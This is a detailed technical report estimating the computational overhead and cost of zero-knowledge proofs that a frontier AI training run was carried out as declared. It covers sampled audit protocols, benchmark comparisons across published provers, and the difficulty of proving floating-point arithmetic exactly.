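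*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a test with more steps, though only for adapter fine-tuning. A laptop checked a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds, compared with 7.6 milliseconds for a single step. For each step, the prover spent about 35% of its time producing the values to be proved, 28% on polynomial arithmetic and 30% on cryptographic operations such as commitments. Speeding up only one of these would therefore have a limited effect, since even eliminating the time spent on commitments would have cut the total by less than a third.

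For a frontier run, joining the proofs of the pieces should take less time than proving the pieces. At 10^7 values per second, a piece that fills an H100's memory takes about half an hour to prove. Joining its proof to the rest adds little if it takes seconds, but doubles the total proving time if it takes as long as proving the piece.

None of these additions sets a floor near 10^4. At the assumed proving speed, a GPU could do 40 million FLOP in the time it spends on one value, and no known law requires that much computation. Moving data does set a minimum, but a much lower one. With attention and lookups included, the prover handles the equivalent of about 10^9 values per token. An H100 can read that many four-byte values from its memory in about 1.2 milliseconds, whereas training on the token takes about 6 milliseconds. A prover that read each value once would therefore add roughly 20%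 to training time. An overhead near 1 looks physically possible as far as data movement is concerned, but keeping the added time to a few percent would need a design that commits to fewer values or processes them without sending them through main memory.

### Who expects practical proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the most direct claim about frontier training. They argue that the present impracticality of proving such a run is "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental", and in June 2026 they estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, or around mid-2029. They expect it to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, roughly five orders of magnitude below the estimate that Baker and colleagues report.

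The two figures measure different things. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count the overhead of making the training repeatable, hashing intermediate results and storing weights. Their training-side percentage excludes the work of producing the proofs an auditor would later request for randomly chosen parts of the training. Their design also depends on solving thirteen open problems, and they have not yet measured its performance at the target scale. The design could succeed without reducing the overhead of a full proof.

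Sun and colleagues describe their system as a marked advance towards practical proofs of training for industrial use, but they do not say when such proofs will be ready or claim that they will work for frontier models.

Most companies in the field are talking about inference. Attestable, an Israeli start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. In its launch post, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and added, "We solved it." Its chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, who previously worked at RAND, told CTech in *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* that the company had made "a significant breakthrough" and developed practical technology for AI labs. He wants the technology to become part of regulation and of agreements between organisations that don't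 trust each other.

The evidence so far is narrower than those statements. As noze points out, Attestable calls its published benchmarks "alpha results", and they cover inference on a model with 31 billion parameters. They don't include a backward pass or a weight update. At launch, the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The breakthrough may be real, but outsiders can't yet judge its security or cost.

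Lagrange Labs has published more of its method. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at the company and several universities, presents what it calls the first efficient system for proving every token of a language model's answer. Lagrange (2025) wrote in its review of the year that verifiable AI had long existed "largely as theory" and that its own work was closing the gap with real systems. This claim, too, is about inference. The paper's fastest reported speed is 1,855 tokens per minute, on small models with many machines working together. At that rate, proving just the forward passes over Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take about 16,000 years.

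Polyhedra, another company working on proofs for AI, has the most ambitious stated goal, "real-time proving", in which producing a proof takes no longer than inference. That would remove the delay for users, but it wouldn't necessarily make proofs cheap, because a company could achieve it by running the prover on a thousand times more machines.

Progress on proving inference matters for training because both need fast proofs of matrix products, attention and activation functions. For instance, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved inference on the small language model GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, with a method that speeds up proofs of both matrix products and non-linear functions. Such gains would carry over to the forward pass of a training step. *zkLLMPoT* uses similar tools, but in October 2026 it still described proofs of the full training process as prohibitively resource-intensive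 for models of this type.

None of these researchers or companies gives a date for a full proof of a frontier training run, and a brief search found no such forecast elsewhere. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues come closest with a forecast of 36 months, but it applies only if a regulator accepts proofs of a random sample.

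## The view that proving less than the whole run is enough

An auditor can check a training run by asking the developer to prove only a few randomly chosen steps. Suppose the developer has falsified M of the run's T steps, and the auditor wants a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. That takes about 3T/M samples. Proving each sampled step takes k/T times as much compute as the whole training run, where k is the overhead factor, so the proofs take about 3k/M times as much compute as training. The length of the run cancels out, so for a given overhead, the compute needed depends on how many steps the developer has to falsify to gain anything.

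*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, says the batches for Llama 3.1 405B grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, which works out to about 1.15 million steps for 15.6 trillion tokens. If 1% of those steps were false, M would be 11,500. At an overhead of 10^4, catching the developer would take 2.6 times as much computation as the training, while a full proof would take 10,000 times as much. If the overhead halves every year, a full proof would need about 12 years to come down to 2.6 times.

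Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have worked out the most detailed plan of this kind, and their forecast of a proof of concept by mid-2029 depends on it. They say proofs now take so much computation because existing systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and try to prove everything. Their design instead checks the floating-point operations that the GPUs performed, and only at randomly chosen places.

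### Fixing the record before the audit

The developer first writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It lists the layers, the number formats, the optimiser, the rule for ordering the data and the order in which machines add up their results. The developer then publishes one hash that combines the hash of this specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. The specification stays private, and a public checking program, the same for every model, reads it inside the proof. This would largely answer the objection that a proof reveals the architecture, although an observer could still infer the number of layers.

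Next, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them. The developer could not have prepared for those items, so this first proof shows that the written specification describes a program that runs on the cluster.

During training, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step. Each step's hashes join a chain, so nobody can later change one entry without changing all that follow. A developer could still invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place, so the auditor also records the traffic between machines. In the stronger version, the auditor owns a passive device on the network cables. In the weaker one, a network card with signed software does the hashing. Neither can record traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

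The auditor chooses a secret random number before training and publishes a commitment to it. After the run, the auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The number stays secret until then because a developer who knew these places in advance could put all the false work elsewhere.

To answer a challenge, the developer loads the stored weights for the challenged step, repeats the computation on GPUs and passes the results to a zkVM, a proof system for ordinary programs. The zkVM checks that the supplied numbers match the published hashes and that the chosen outputs follow from their inputs, without repeating the training step. It also checks that each layer's output hash is the next layer's input hash and that the new weights follow from the old ones.

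The developer has to be able to recover the weights for any step the auditor might choose. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so a rolling window of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Keeping all 1.15 million steps would take about 930 petabytes. The developer could instead replay the run exactly from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor could check each window before the developer deletes it. A missing record counts as a failed audit, since otherwise a developer could hide a violation by deleting the records that show it.

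### Why 4,605 entries

Within a chosen step, the auditor checks a random sample of entries from each matrix product. As with sampled steps, if 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of k entries misses all of them with probability 0.99^k. Reducing that probability to 10^-20 takes about ln(10^20)/0.01 ≈ 4,605 entries, whatever the size of the matrix.

Checking 4,605 samples is less reliable for small errors. If a developer falsifies the results for one token out of 2,048, only 0.05% of the entries are wrong, and the check misses them about 11% of the time. If the developer falsifies one column out of 16,384, the check misses it about three times in four. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their case for security when fewer than 1% of entries are wrong rests on several overlapping safeguards, not a theorem.

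The 10^-20 figure also applies only after the auditor has picked a false step and the right matrix within it. The guarantee for the run is weaker, though still strong. If the auditor samples 1,000 steps and 1% of all steps are false, the chance of missing every false step is 4.3×10^-5.

### The price of an audit

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count the cost in constraints, the elementary equations that a proof system has to satisfy. They assume that one multiplication and addition in floating point takes about 90 constraints and that a GPU proves a million constraints per second. A full step of Llama 3.1 405B then takes 2.6×10^13 constraints. On 1,024 GPUs that is about seven hours of work, or $14,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. They propose a mixture of cheap and expensive challenges:

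| Challenge | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| Full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |
| All challenges | | | $326,000 |

The total is about 0.33% of the assumed $100 million training cost. The developer also pays 2–10% more for the training itself. Hashing adds 0.5–1.5%, and nearly all the rest comes from making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable.

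If a run has 100,000 steps, challenging every one would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Even that would not prove the full run, because the auditor would still check only samples of each matrix, and the "full step" covers only a tiny part of a real one.

### A step of 2,048 tokens

The figure for a full step comes from a table of matrix dimensions for 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B used up to 16 million tokens per step, almost 8,000 times as many. A hundred thousand steps of 2,048 tokens would cover 205 million tokens, or 0.0013% of the model's training data.

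Part of the estimate still holds after this correction. Checking one output entry in the forward pass takes the same amount of computation however many tokens are in the batch. The hashing estimate also holds, because thousands of GPUs share the work. With 16,384 GPUs, each would hash about 17 gigabytes per step. At the paper's assumed speed, that would take about 0.2 seconds of a roughly six-second step.

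The backward pass is expensive to check because each entry of a weight gradient adds up one product for every token in the batch. Checking one entry therefore takes 16 million multiplications instead of 2,048. With 4,605 entries checked from each of seven gradient matrices in each of 126 layers, a whole-batch step needs about 5.9×10^15 constraints and costs about $3.3 million. Ten such challenges would cost a third of the training budget, and checking every step this way would cost around $3 trillion.

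An auditor could avoid that bill by checking only a sample of slices, each 2,048 tokens long. The run contains 7.6 billion such slices. Checking 300 of them would cost about $4.2 million and give a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the slices. The developer would also have to prove that the machines added the slices' gradients correctly. The paper's specification records the order of those additions, but its budget for a step does not include them.

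The slice also shows that the audit saves compute by covering so little of the run, not by making proofs more efficient. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 needs about 12 seconds to train on 2,048 tokens, whereas proving that training takes 26 million GPU-seconds. The overhead is about two million times, which is four times the estimate from Baker and colleagues that the paper aims to beat, even though the proof checks only samples of the matrices.

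### What a developer could still hide

A developer could secretly train a stronger model and swap its weights in at one step of the declared run, while running every other step honestly. An auditor who samples 1,000 of the 1.15 million steps has a 0.09% chance of checking the step with the swap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that one carefully placed bad step escapes most audits.

An extra check that takes little compute would make the swap harder. Meta's optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight in each step by an amount on the order of the learning rate, which peaked at 8×10^-5. An auditor could open a few random weights before and after every step and reject any larger jump. If a typical weight has to move by 0.01, the developer must spread the swap over at least 125 steps. An auditor who sampled 1,000 steps would still catch this only about 10% of the time.

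The starting weights are another gap. The protocol fixes them but does not yet prove that they were random, so a developer could begin the declared run with a model that had already been trained for months. The remedy is probably simple, since a public rule could generate the weights from a random number and the auditor could check some of them. The paper leaves this to a later version.

The protocol is much better suited to checking a compute limit, because a developer who wants to hide a lot of compute has to falsify a lot of the record. A wider model changes the shape of the committed weights, a deeper one produces gradients that don't match the declared layers, and extra steps produce extra traffic between machines. If the developer trains on twice the declared data, half the inputs come from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks detect this 99% of the time. If it trains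 on ten times the declared data, two checks are enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7–14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges. These checks need little or no proof of the backward pass, so the correction for batch size hardly affects them, except perhaps in the first proof.

### The 36-month estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their forecast with the six to ten years they expect special verification chips to take. Their forecast is conditional on coordinated progress in cryptography, systems, hardware and machine learning. Of their thirteen open problems, they consider proving the backward pass the riskiest. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a network of even a million parameters, and that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

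Taken literally, that is too pessimistic. Abbaszadeh and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, have both proved training steps for networks of about 10 million parameters. But those proofs used whole-number arithmetic, and the new design requires a proof that matches the GPU's floating-point gradients bit for bit. The first target is a million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. Llama 3.1 405B is about 400,000 times larger.

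The price is also uncertain because the assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and a multiplication and addition could take anywhere from 50 to 150 constraints. Chips also make occasional silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, so an honest developer could fail a check and a dishonest one might blame false work on hardware faults.

The first version would cover only dense pre-training, in which every weight is used to process every token. It would leave out models that activate only some of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning after pre-training, and runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the first two as increasingly important to frontier capability. They present all three as additions to the protocol, but a regulator in 2029 would need several of them to audit a typical frontier model. Three years looks plausible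 for a demonstration on a dense model but optimistic for a working audit of the largest runs.

### One token in a billion

Sampling can make even a millionfold overhead tolerable in some settings. For example, a data centre's operator may claim to be running finished models and not training new ones. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion at that overhead. An auditor who chooses those tokens at random will probably catch the operator before it has passed off many billions of false ones. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a billion false tokens could carry at most about two gigabytes out of the data centre.

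Each token depends on the text before it. If a proof had to cover 10,000 earlier tokens as well, the computation needed could rise by another factor of 10,000. The operator can avoid this by publishing hashes of the keys and values, the intermediate numbers that a model stores for each token it has processed. A proof then has to cover only the newest token.

That solution creates a much larger loophole. Each false token now comes with false keys and values, which take up about 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B. A billion false tokens could carry around 500 terabytes, more than 600 times the size of the model's weights. An operator who was secretly training could use this to pass many weight updates between machines. The auditor would need to sample more often or limit the traffic in some other way.

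Mistakes in the proof program are also a risk. If a programmer leaves out a constraint, a prover may be able to prove false statements, and taking more samples will not reveal the mistake.

For a declared training run, checking single tokens is not enough. The weight update adds up contributions from the whole batch, so a correct proof for one token does not verify the sum. An auditor could also check random entries of the gradient, but each entry depends on all the tokens in the batch.

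### Proving that a model is close to the best one

An auditor may be able to check the finished model instead of following the training. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model lies within a certain distance of the mathematically best model for its data. They do this mainly for security, because if the developer picks the random seed, even a flawless proof of the training process may certify a biased model.

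The method applies to convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)², it is lowest at w = 3, and its slope is 2(w − 3), which changes at a constant rate of 2. If the slope at the final w is 0.02, then w is 0.02/2 = 0.01 from the best value. More generally, when the slope changes at a rate of at least μ everywhere, the distance to the optimum is at most the size of the slope divided by μ. One calculation on the finished model therefore bounds its distance from the optimum, regardless of the path training took or the number of steps.

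Language models don't have such a loss. Theirs has many valleys and flat places, so a small gradient does not show that a model is near the best one. Developers also usually stop training while the loss is still falling.

Even without that obstacle, the saving would be small for a frontier run. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset takes a forward and backward pass on every token, which is as much computation as the training itself if training goes through the data about once. Tan and colleagues' method saves work when training makes many passes over a smaller dataset, as is common for simple models.

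Where the method works, it links the model to the committed data but not to a particular training procedure. A developer could have used ten times the declared compute, or started from someone else's model, and ended up with the same model.

### Proving the loss of a finished model

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, does work on language models, because it proves only how well a model performs. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable results. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer runs the model once on each text and proves the result with the sumcheck and lookup methods described earlier.

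The proof takes an estimated 131 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. This estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic data, with some costs interpolated, rather than the time of a complete proof. The developer must also commit to the weights once, which takes a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for this model.

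A rough extrapolation suggests this would be affordable at the frontier. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the commitment would take 14 to 16 hours on one such GPU, if it had enough memory. If proving time grew in proportion to the parameters, a 512-token text would take a little over an hour, and a test on a million tokens would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400 at $2 an hour. The true cost may be lower, because proving time grew more slowly than the parameters in the tests. Longer texts would raise it, because comparing tokens in attention already takes more than half the proving time at 512 tokens.

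The "PoT" in *zkLLMPoT* stands for "proof of training", but the proof contains no training data, backward pass or optimiser. A developer could have used forbidden data, copied another company's weights or exceeded a compute limit, and the proof would look the same. *zkLLMPoT* warns against reading the result as a guarantee of where a model came from.

The result is also stronger evidence when the developer wants to show that its model is capable, because it has to commit to a model that scores well. A developer that wants to stay below a regulatory threshold could instead commit to an early or deliberately weakened version. The regulator would then need further proofs that the developer's customers are using the committed model.

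### Which claims still need a full proof

A full proof of training is unnecessary for claims about what a model can do. A loss proof is more direct evidence for such claims and costs thousands of dollars. A full proof could be less useful, since a perfectly executed training procedure can still produce a poor or biased model.

A limit on training compute suits partial proof almost as well. The developer has to falsify a large part of the run to get round the limit, so random checks and network records should be enough if Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues can make their protocol work. The remaining weak points are the starting weights and undeclared runs, which a full proof would miss too.

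Sampling helps much less when a small change is valuable. If a developer can swap models over 125 steps, M is 125, and at an overhead of 10^4, a 95% chance of catching the swap costs 240 times as much as training. Reducing that to 10% of the training cost would require an overhead of about 4. A full proof on the same budget needs an overhead of 0.1, so sampling saves between five and six years rather than 12 if the overhead halves annually.

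If a cheater needs only one false step, sampling saves almost no work, since the auditor has to check 95% of the steps for a 95% chance of finding it. A state that fears one hidden change to a rival's model would still want a full proof, or a design in which one error anywhere invalidates the final proof.

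## How large the overhead of proving a training step is today

The overhead factor determines how much computation full proofs and sampled audits need, and estimates so far range from a thousand to half a million. Measurements should narrow that range, but each published one uses a different network and machine, and some compare the prover with a mostly idle GPU. The measurements can be put on one scale by dividing the FLOP in each computation by the proving time, then comparing the result with the speed at which the same hardware normally trains. The A100, the GPU used in most of these experiments, has a peak speed of 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second in a 16-bit format. At 40% of peak, the fraction assumed earlier for the H100, its normal training speed is 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second.

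### One conversion in full

*zkDL*, from 2023, is old but still gives the clearest measurement of a complete training step. Sun and colleagues trained a plain network on small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. The network had eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs.

1. It has 3,072 × 1,024 + 7 × 1,024² + 1,024 × 10 weights, or about 10.5 million.
2. A training step on 64 images takes 6 × 10.5 million × 64 FLOP, or about 4.0×10^9.
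3. The prover needs 0.86 seconds per step on an A100, so it proves 4.7×10^9 FLOP per second.
4. The A100 normally does 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second, so the overhead is about 27,000.

The 0.86 seconds is an average over 1,024 steps proved together. For the same network on the same type of GPU, proving a step by itself takes 6.2 seconds, an overhead of 190,000. If the prover also works through the layers one at a time, it takes 49 seconds, an overhead of 1.5 million. Combining steps is faster because it gives the GPU enough work to do in parallel, but the gain stops at about 16 steps, when the GPU's memory is full.

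The overhead also depends on batch size. With 16 images per step instead of 64, training uses a quarter of the FLOP, but the prover takes 0.85 seconds, about as long as with 64, so the overhead rises to about 105,000. This fits the earlier count of committed values, in which the weights account for most of the proving work when batches are small.

The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, but the network is much simpler than a language model. It has no attention or normalisation, and it uses a squared-error loss, which needs only multiplication and addition. All numbers are 32-bit integers, scaled so that adjacent values differ by 2^-16. Checking a single step took 6.3 seconds, as long as proving it. The checking time fell to 0.19 seconds per step only when the prover combined 1,024 steps.

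### Other proofs on small models

Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, takes 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, on a batch of 16. An earlier version of the paper gave 22 minutes.

The usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight doesn't work here, because VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the usual size for a version this small, a forward pass takes about 3.1×10^8 FLOP and a training step on 16 images about 1.5×10^10. The prover therefore handles 1.6×10^7 FLOP per second, about 1/290 of the rate of Sun and colleagues' prover. Kaizen is slower partly because it also combines every step into one short proof.

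The overhead depends heavily on the machine that does the ordinary training. It is about 61,000 compared with a server processor that trains at 10^12 FLOP per second. It is 7.7 million compared with an A100 at its normal speed, because the GPU would finish the step in 0.12 milliseconds. A real GPU would take longer on such a small network because starting each operation takes time. A training time of 1.8 milliseconds, which would explain Baker and colleagues' overhead of 5×10^5, is therefore plausible.

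The effect is even larger for the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues, whose overhead of about 4,200 compares proving and training on the same kind of processor. One pass over the data takes about 1.1×10^9 FLOP, so their prover handled about 2.6×10^5 FLOP per second. An A100 could do the same training in 9 microseconds, which would make the overhead almost 500 million. That figure is unsuitable for a forecast because it compares proving and training on different hardware, and Kaizen's 7.7 million has the same problem if its prover ran on an ordinary processor. About 88% of Garg and colleagues' proving time was spent on the data checks, which a developer could reuse when training another model on the same data.

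Newer work on complete training steps has not reported faster proving. Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues (2026) prove a training round of LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, in roughly 150 seconds. LeNet needs about 2.5 million FLOP to train on one image, so even a round of 1,000 images would mean only 1.7×10^7 FLOP per second, close to Kaizen's speed. The paper's advance is its 70-kilobyte proof, which is 10 to 15 times smaller than those in earlier work. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extends proofs of training to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and reuse the same weights throughout. It also uses whole-number arithmetic. Both papers widen the choice of designs but do little to reduce the overhead of proving a large run.

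### Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters

The experiments with the largest models involve fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, presented in February 2026) proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of adapter fine-tuning that trains only pairs of thin matrices. Liao and colleagues add the product of each pair to one type of matrix in the attention layers and train on a single text per step.

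On one A100, proving a training step took 122 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion. Making the commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. An ordinary step of the Llama model took 0.89 seconds, so the proof took 137 times as long as the step, or 312 times as long with the commitments included. The paper rounds its slowdown to about three orders of magnitude.

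These ratios understate the overhead for a GPU working at full speed. The ordinary step took 0.47 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.25 seconds for one with 8 billion, which is less than three times as long. At full speed, the larger model would have taken about eight times as long as the smaller one.

Counting FLOP avoids this problem. A LoRA step takes about 4 FLOP per weight and token, with two for the forward pass and two to carry the gradient back through the layers. It needs no gradients for the frozen weights. The calculated overhead depends on the length of the text. For OPT-13B and 512 tokens, the prover handles 1.1×10^11 FLOP per second, and the overhead is about 1,200. For 2,048 tokens, the overhead is about 290.

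A rough check favours the shorter text, of 512 tokens. The prover needs five table lookups for each output of the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, and OPT-13B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. A text of 2,048 tokens would therefore require about 34 billion lookups, or 135 million per second, while one of 512 tokens would require 8 million per second. For comparison, Sun and colleagues' prover must have handled at least about 12 million values per second on the same type of GPU. The two provers aren't similar enough for this check to be conclusive, but 1,200 is the safer number.

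Including the commitments would raise the figure to about 3,800, but that is too pessimistic for a long run. In fine-tuning, the frozen weights need only one commitment for all steps. In full training, the commitments must be repeated at every step, but they are spread over millions of tokens instead of 512.

As the earlier estimate assumed, the activations seem to determine most of the proving time in large models. From the 3-billion to the 13-billion-parameter model, proving time only doubled, while the number of parameters rose about fourfold. The number of layers multiplied by their width rose 2.4-fold, much closer to the increase in proving time. The time for commitments follows no such simple pattern, since they took 304 seconds for one 13-billion-parameter model and 554 seconds for the other.

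Liao and colleagues still prove less than a full training step. Their proof covers neither the AdamW optimiser nor gradients for the large weight matrices. The paper describes protocols for softmax, activation functions, transposes and element-wise products, but none for the square root in normalisation. Its equations for the backward pass carry the gradient to the trained matrices but omit the gradient through the attention scores, which the layers below also need. A prover that also covered these missing parts would be slower.

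*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports a much shorter time, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens. The overhead can't be calculated because the headline result doesn't include the model's size. If the model had 1 billion parameters and ran on an A100, the overhead would be 250 to 480 times, and lower for a larger model. The method also approximates some functions, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 2–3%.

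### A check from inference

Proofs of inference provide a separate check on the overhead, since a training step begins with a forward pass. zkLLM, a system from 2024, proves inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters in a reported time of under 15 minutes. If the text was 2,048 tokens long, the forward pass took 5.3×10^13 FLOP, so the prover handled about 5.9×10^10 FLOP per second, an overhead of about 2,100 on an A100. The overhead is about 1,200 based on the time *zkLLMPoT* estimates for the same model size.

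| Proof | Computation | FLOP proved per second | Overhead at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, one pass assumed | 2.6×10^5 | 4,200 on a processor |
| Sun and colleagues | Full step, 10 million weights, batch 64 | 4.7×10^9 | 27,000 on an A100 |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Full step, 10 million weights, batch 16 | 1.6×10^7 | 61,000 on a processor, 7.7 million on an A100 |
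| Liao and colleagues | LoRA step, 13 billion weights, 512 tokens assumed | 1.1×10^11 | 1,200 on an A100 |
| zkLLM | Inference, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens assumed | 5.9×10^10 | 2,100 on an A100 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Inference, 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 1.0×10^11 | 1,200 on an A100 |

The three results for large models are within a factor of two of each other, although two depend on an assumed text length. They also aren't fully independent, because Liao and colleagues took their lookup method from zkLLM.

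### Why some measurements exceed a million

In an informal experiment from 2026, proving that a small language model had produced a given token took over a million times as long as the ordinary forward pass. That overhead is several hundred times zkLLM's.

Much of the gap probably comes from proving one token at a time. The prover has to account for every weight, but the model uses each weight for only 2 FLOP per token. If an A100 running the prover handles 10 million weights per second, handling the weights alone takes about 6 million times as long as the model's computation would at the GPU's normal speed. A text of 512 tokens spreads the same work over 512 times as many FLOP. The measured overhead was lower than 6 million, perhaps partly because GPUs process single tokens far below their normal speed, which makes the ordinary pass slow too.

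The models and inputs in this experiment were tiny, so fixed overhead also took up a large share of the proving time. *zkDL* shows how large this effect can be, since combining steps and layers made its prover 57 times faster without changing the network. Other users' work on the same GPU can also distort a benchmark, and *zkLLMPoT* reports slowdowns of up to 70 times from this.

Number formats account for roughly another tenfold difference in overhead. The proof with the million-fold overhead reproduced the GPU's floating-point arithmetic exactly. A version using whole numbers ran about ten times faster. The other systems in the table use scaled whole numbers or finite-field arithmetic throughout.

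That choice may understate the overhead for frontier training. If values are spaced 2^-16 apart, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 1.5×10^-5. For Llama 3.1 405B, AdamW's typical update was about 8×10^-5 at the peak learning rate. Once the rate falls below a tenth of that peak, a typical update would round to zero and the weight would stop changing. A frontier run would need finer spacing for at least the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Extra precision in the weights would add little overhead when each training step covers millions of tokens, but extra precision in the activations would require more lookups for every token.

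The overhead also looks lower when the proved training step leaves out some operations. A network without attention leaves out what may take the most computation to prove in a language model. Fine-tuning leaves out the weight gradients, but this matters less because they are ordinary matrix products.

### A low, a central and a high starting value

The following values are estimates, based on the measurements above, for a complete training step of a dense model like Llama 3.1 405B, proved in fixed-point arithmetic on H100s.

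The central estimate of the overhead is 10^4. It starts from an overhead of about 1,200 for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. A frontier model is 3.2 times as wide, which makes most activations 3.2 times rarer per FLOP, but texts of 8,192 tokens produce about five times as many attention scores per FLOP. If attention takes half the proving time at 512 tokens, these changes together raise the overhead to about 3,300.

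Moving from A100s to H100s roughly doubles the overhead, to 6,600. An H100 trains about 3.2 times as fast as an A100, but its memory is only about 1.6 times as fast, and much of the gain in training speed comes from matrix hardware that the prover can't easily use. Including the weight gradients lowers the overhead by about a third, to 4,400, because they add 50% to the FLOP of a LoRA step but very little proving. The operations that Liao and colleagues leave out, and the work of joining the pieces into one proof, could double it again, to about 9,000. The earlier estimate, based on counting committed values and including attention and lookups, was 16,000. Both calculations rely on several guesses, so their agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence.

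The low value is 10^3, which assumes that a frontier prover can match the overhead already measured for large models on A100s. New methods would have to offset the effect of longer texts and faster GPUs, most likely by avoiding a commitment to every attention score. An even lower starting value can't be ruled out. Attestable's inference benchmarks, as quoted by noze, give a speed of 53 tokens per second, which would mean an overhead of about 120 on an H100, but that figure is still unverified and covers only a forward pass.

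The high value is 10^5. Sun and colleagues proved complete training steps with overheads of 27,000 to 105,000, and doubling these for the H100 gives 54,000 to 210,000. The high value assumes that large batches bring no net reduction in overhead. They probably do reduce the overhead for the weights, but a frontier prover would also have to move petabytes of intermediate values, and training might need much higher precision than these experiments used, which could cancel the reduction. Baker and colleagues' estimate is five times higher. It would be a reasonable starting point only for a prover that kept the inefficiencies of small experiments or reproduced floating-point arithmetic.

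All three values are long extrapolations. One training step of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 million tokens takes 3.9×10^19 FLOP, about 2.6 billion times as many as the VGG-11 step, the largest single complete step in the table. The LoRA proof is closer in scale, but Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters, and its step takes about 1.5 million times as many FLOP. At an overhead of 10^4, proving that step would take 31 years on a single H100.

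A much smaller experiment could test the central value. A complete training step on 100,000 tokens for a one-billion-parameter model takes about 6×10^14 FLOP. At the same overhead, one H100 would prove it in about four hours, or perhaps a day if the smaller model's narrower layers make proving less efficient. The computing time would cost less than $100. Writing a prover that covers the whole backward pass would be harder than running it.

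## Whether the proof must reproduce floating-point arithmetic

The starting overheads above assume that the prover works with scaled whole numbers. Frontier developers train in floating point, so a proof at those overheads would cover a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs ran. Proving the exact floating-point computation would raise the overhead from around 10^4 to more than 10^10.

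### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the chip rounds after almost every operation. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real formats keep a different number of digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

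These three numbers also break Freivalds' test. Let A be the row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (100, 0.4) and (0, 0.4). Their product C is (100, 0.8), which needs no rounding. If the verifier draws r = (1, 1), then Cr rounds to 101. But Br rounds to (100, 0.4), so A(Br) rounds to 100. The two results differ, so an honest prover fails the test. Ordinary sumcheck also fails because it tests for exact equality too.

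### The price of an exact match

Without such a shortcut, the prover has to check every multiplication and addition in every matrix product. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume 90 constraints per multiply-add and a million constraints per second, which would let one GPU prove about 11,000 multiply-adds per second. An H100 at its normal training speed carries out 2×10^14 multiply-adds per second, so the overhead is about 1.8×10^10. Proving a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $250 quadrillion. If the overhead halved every year, it would take about 21 years just to reach 10^4, today's central estimate for fixed-point arithmetic.

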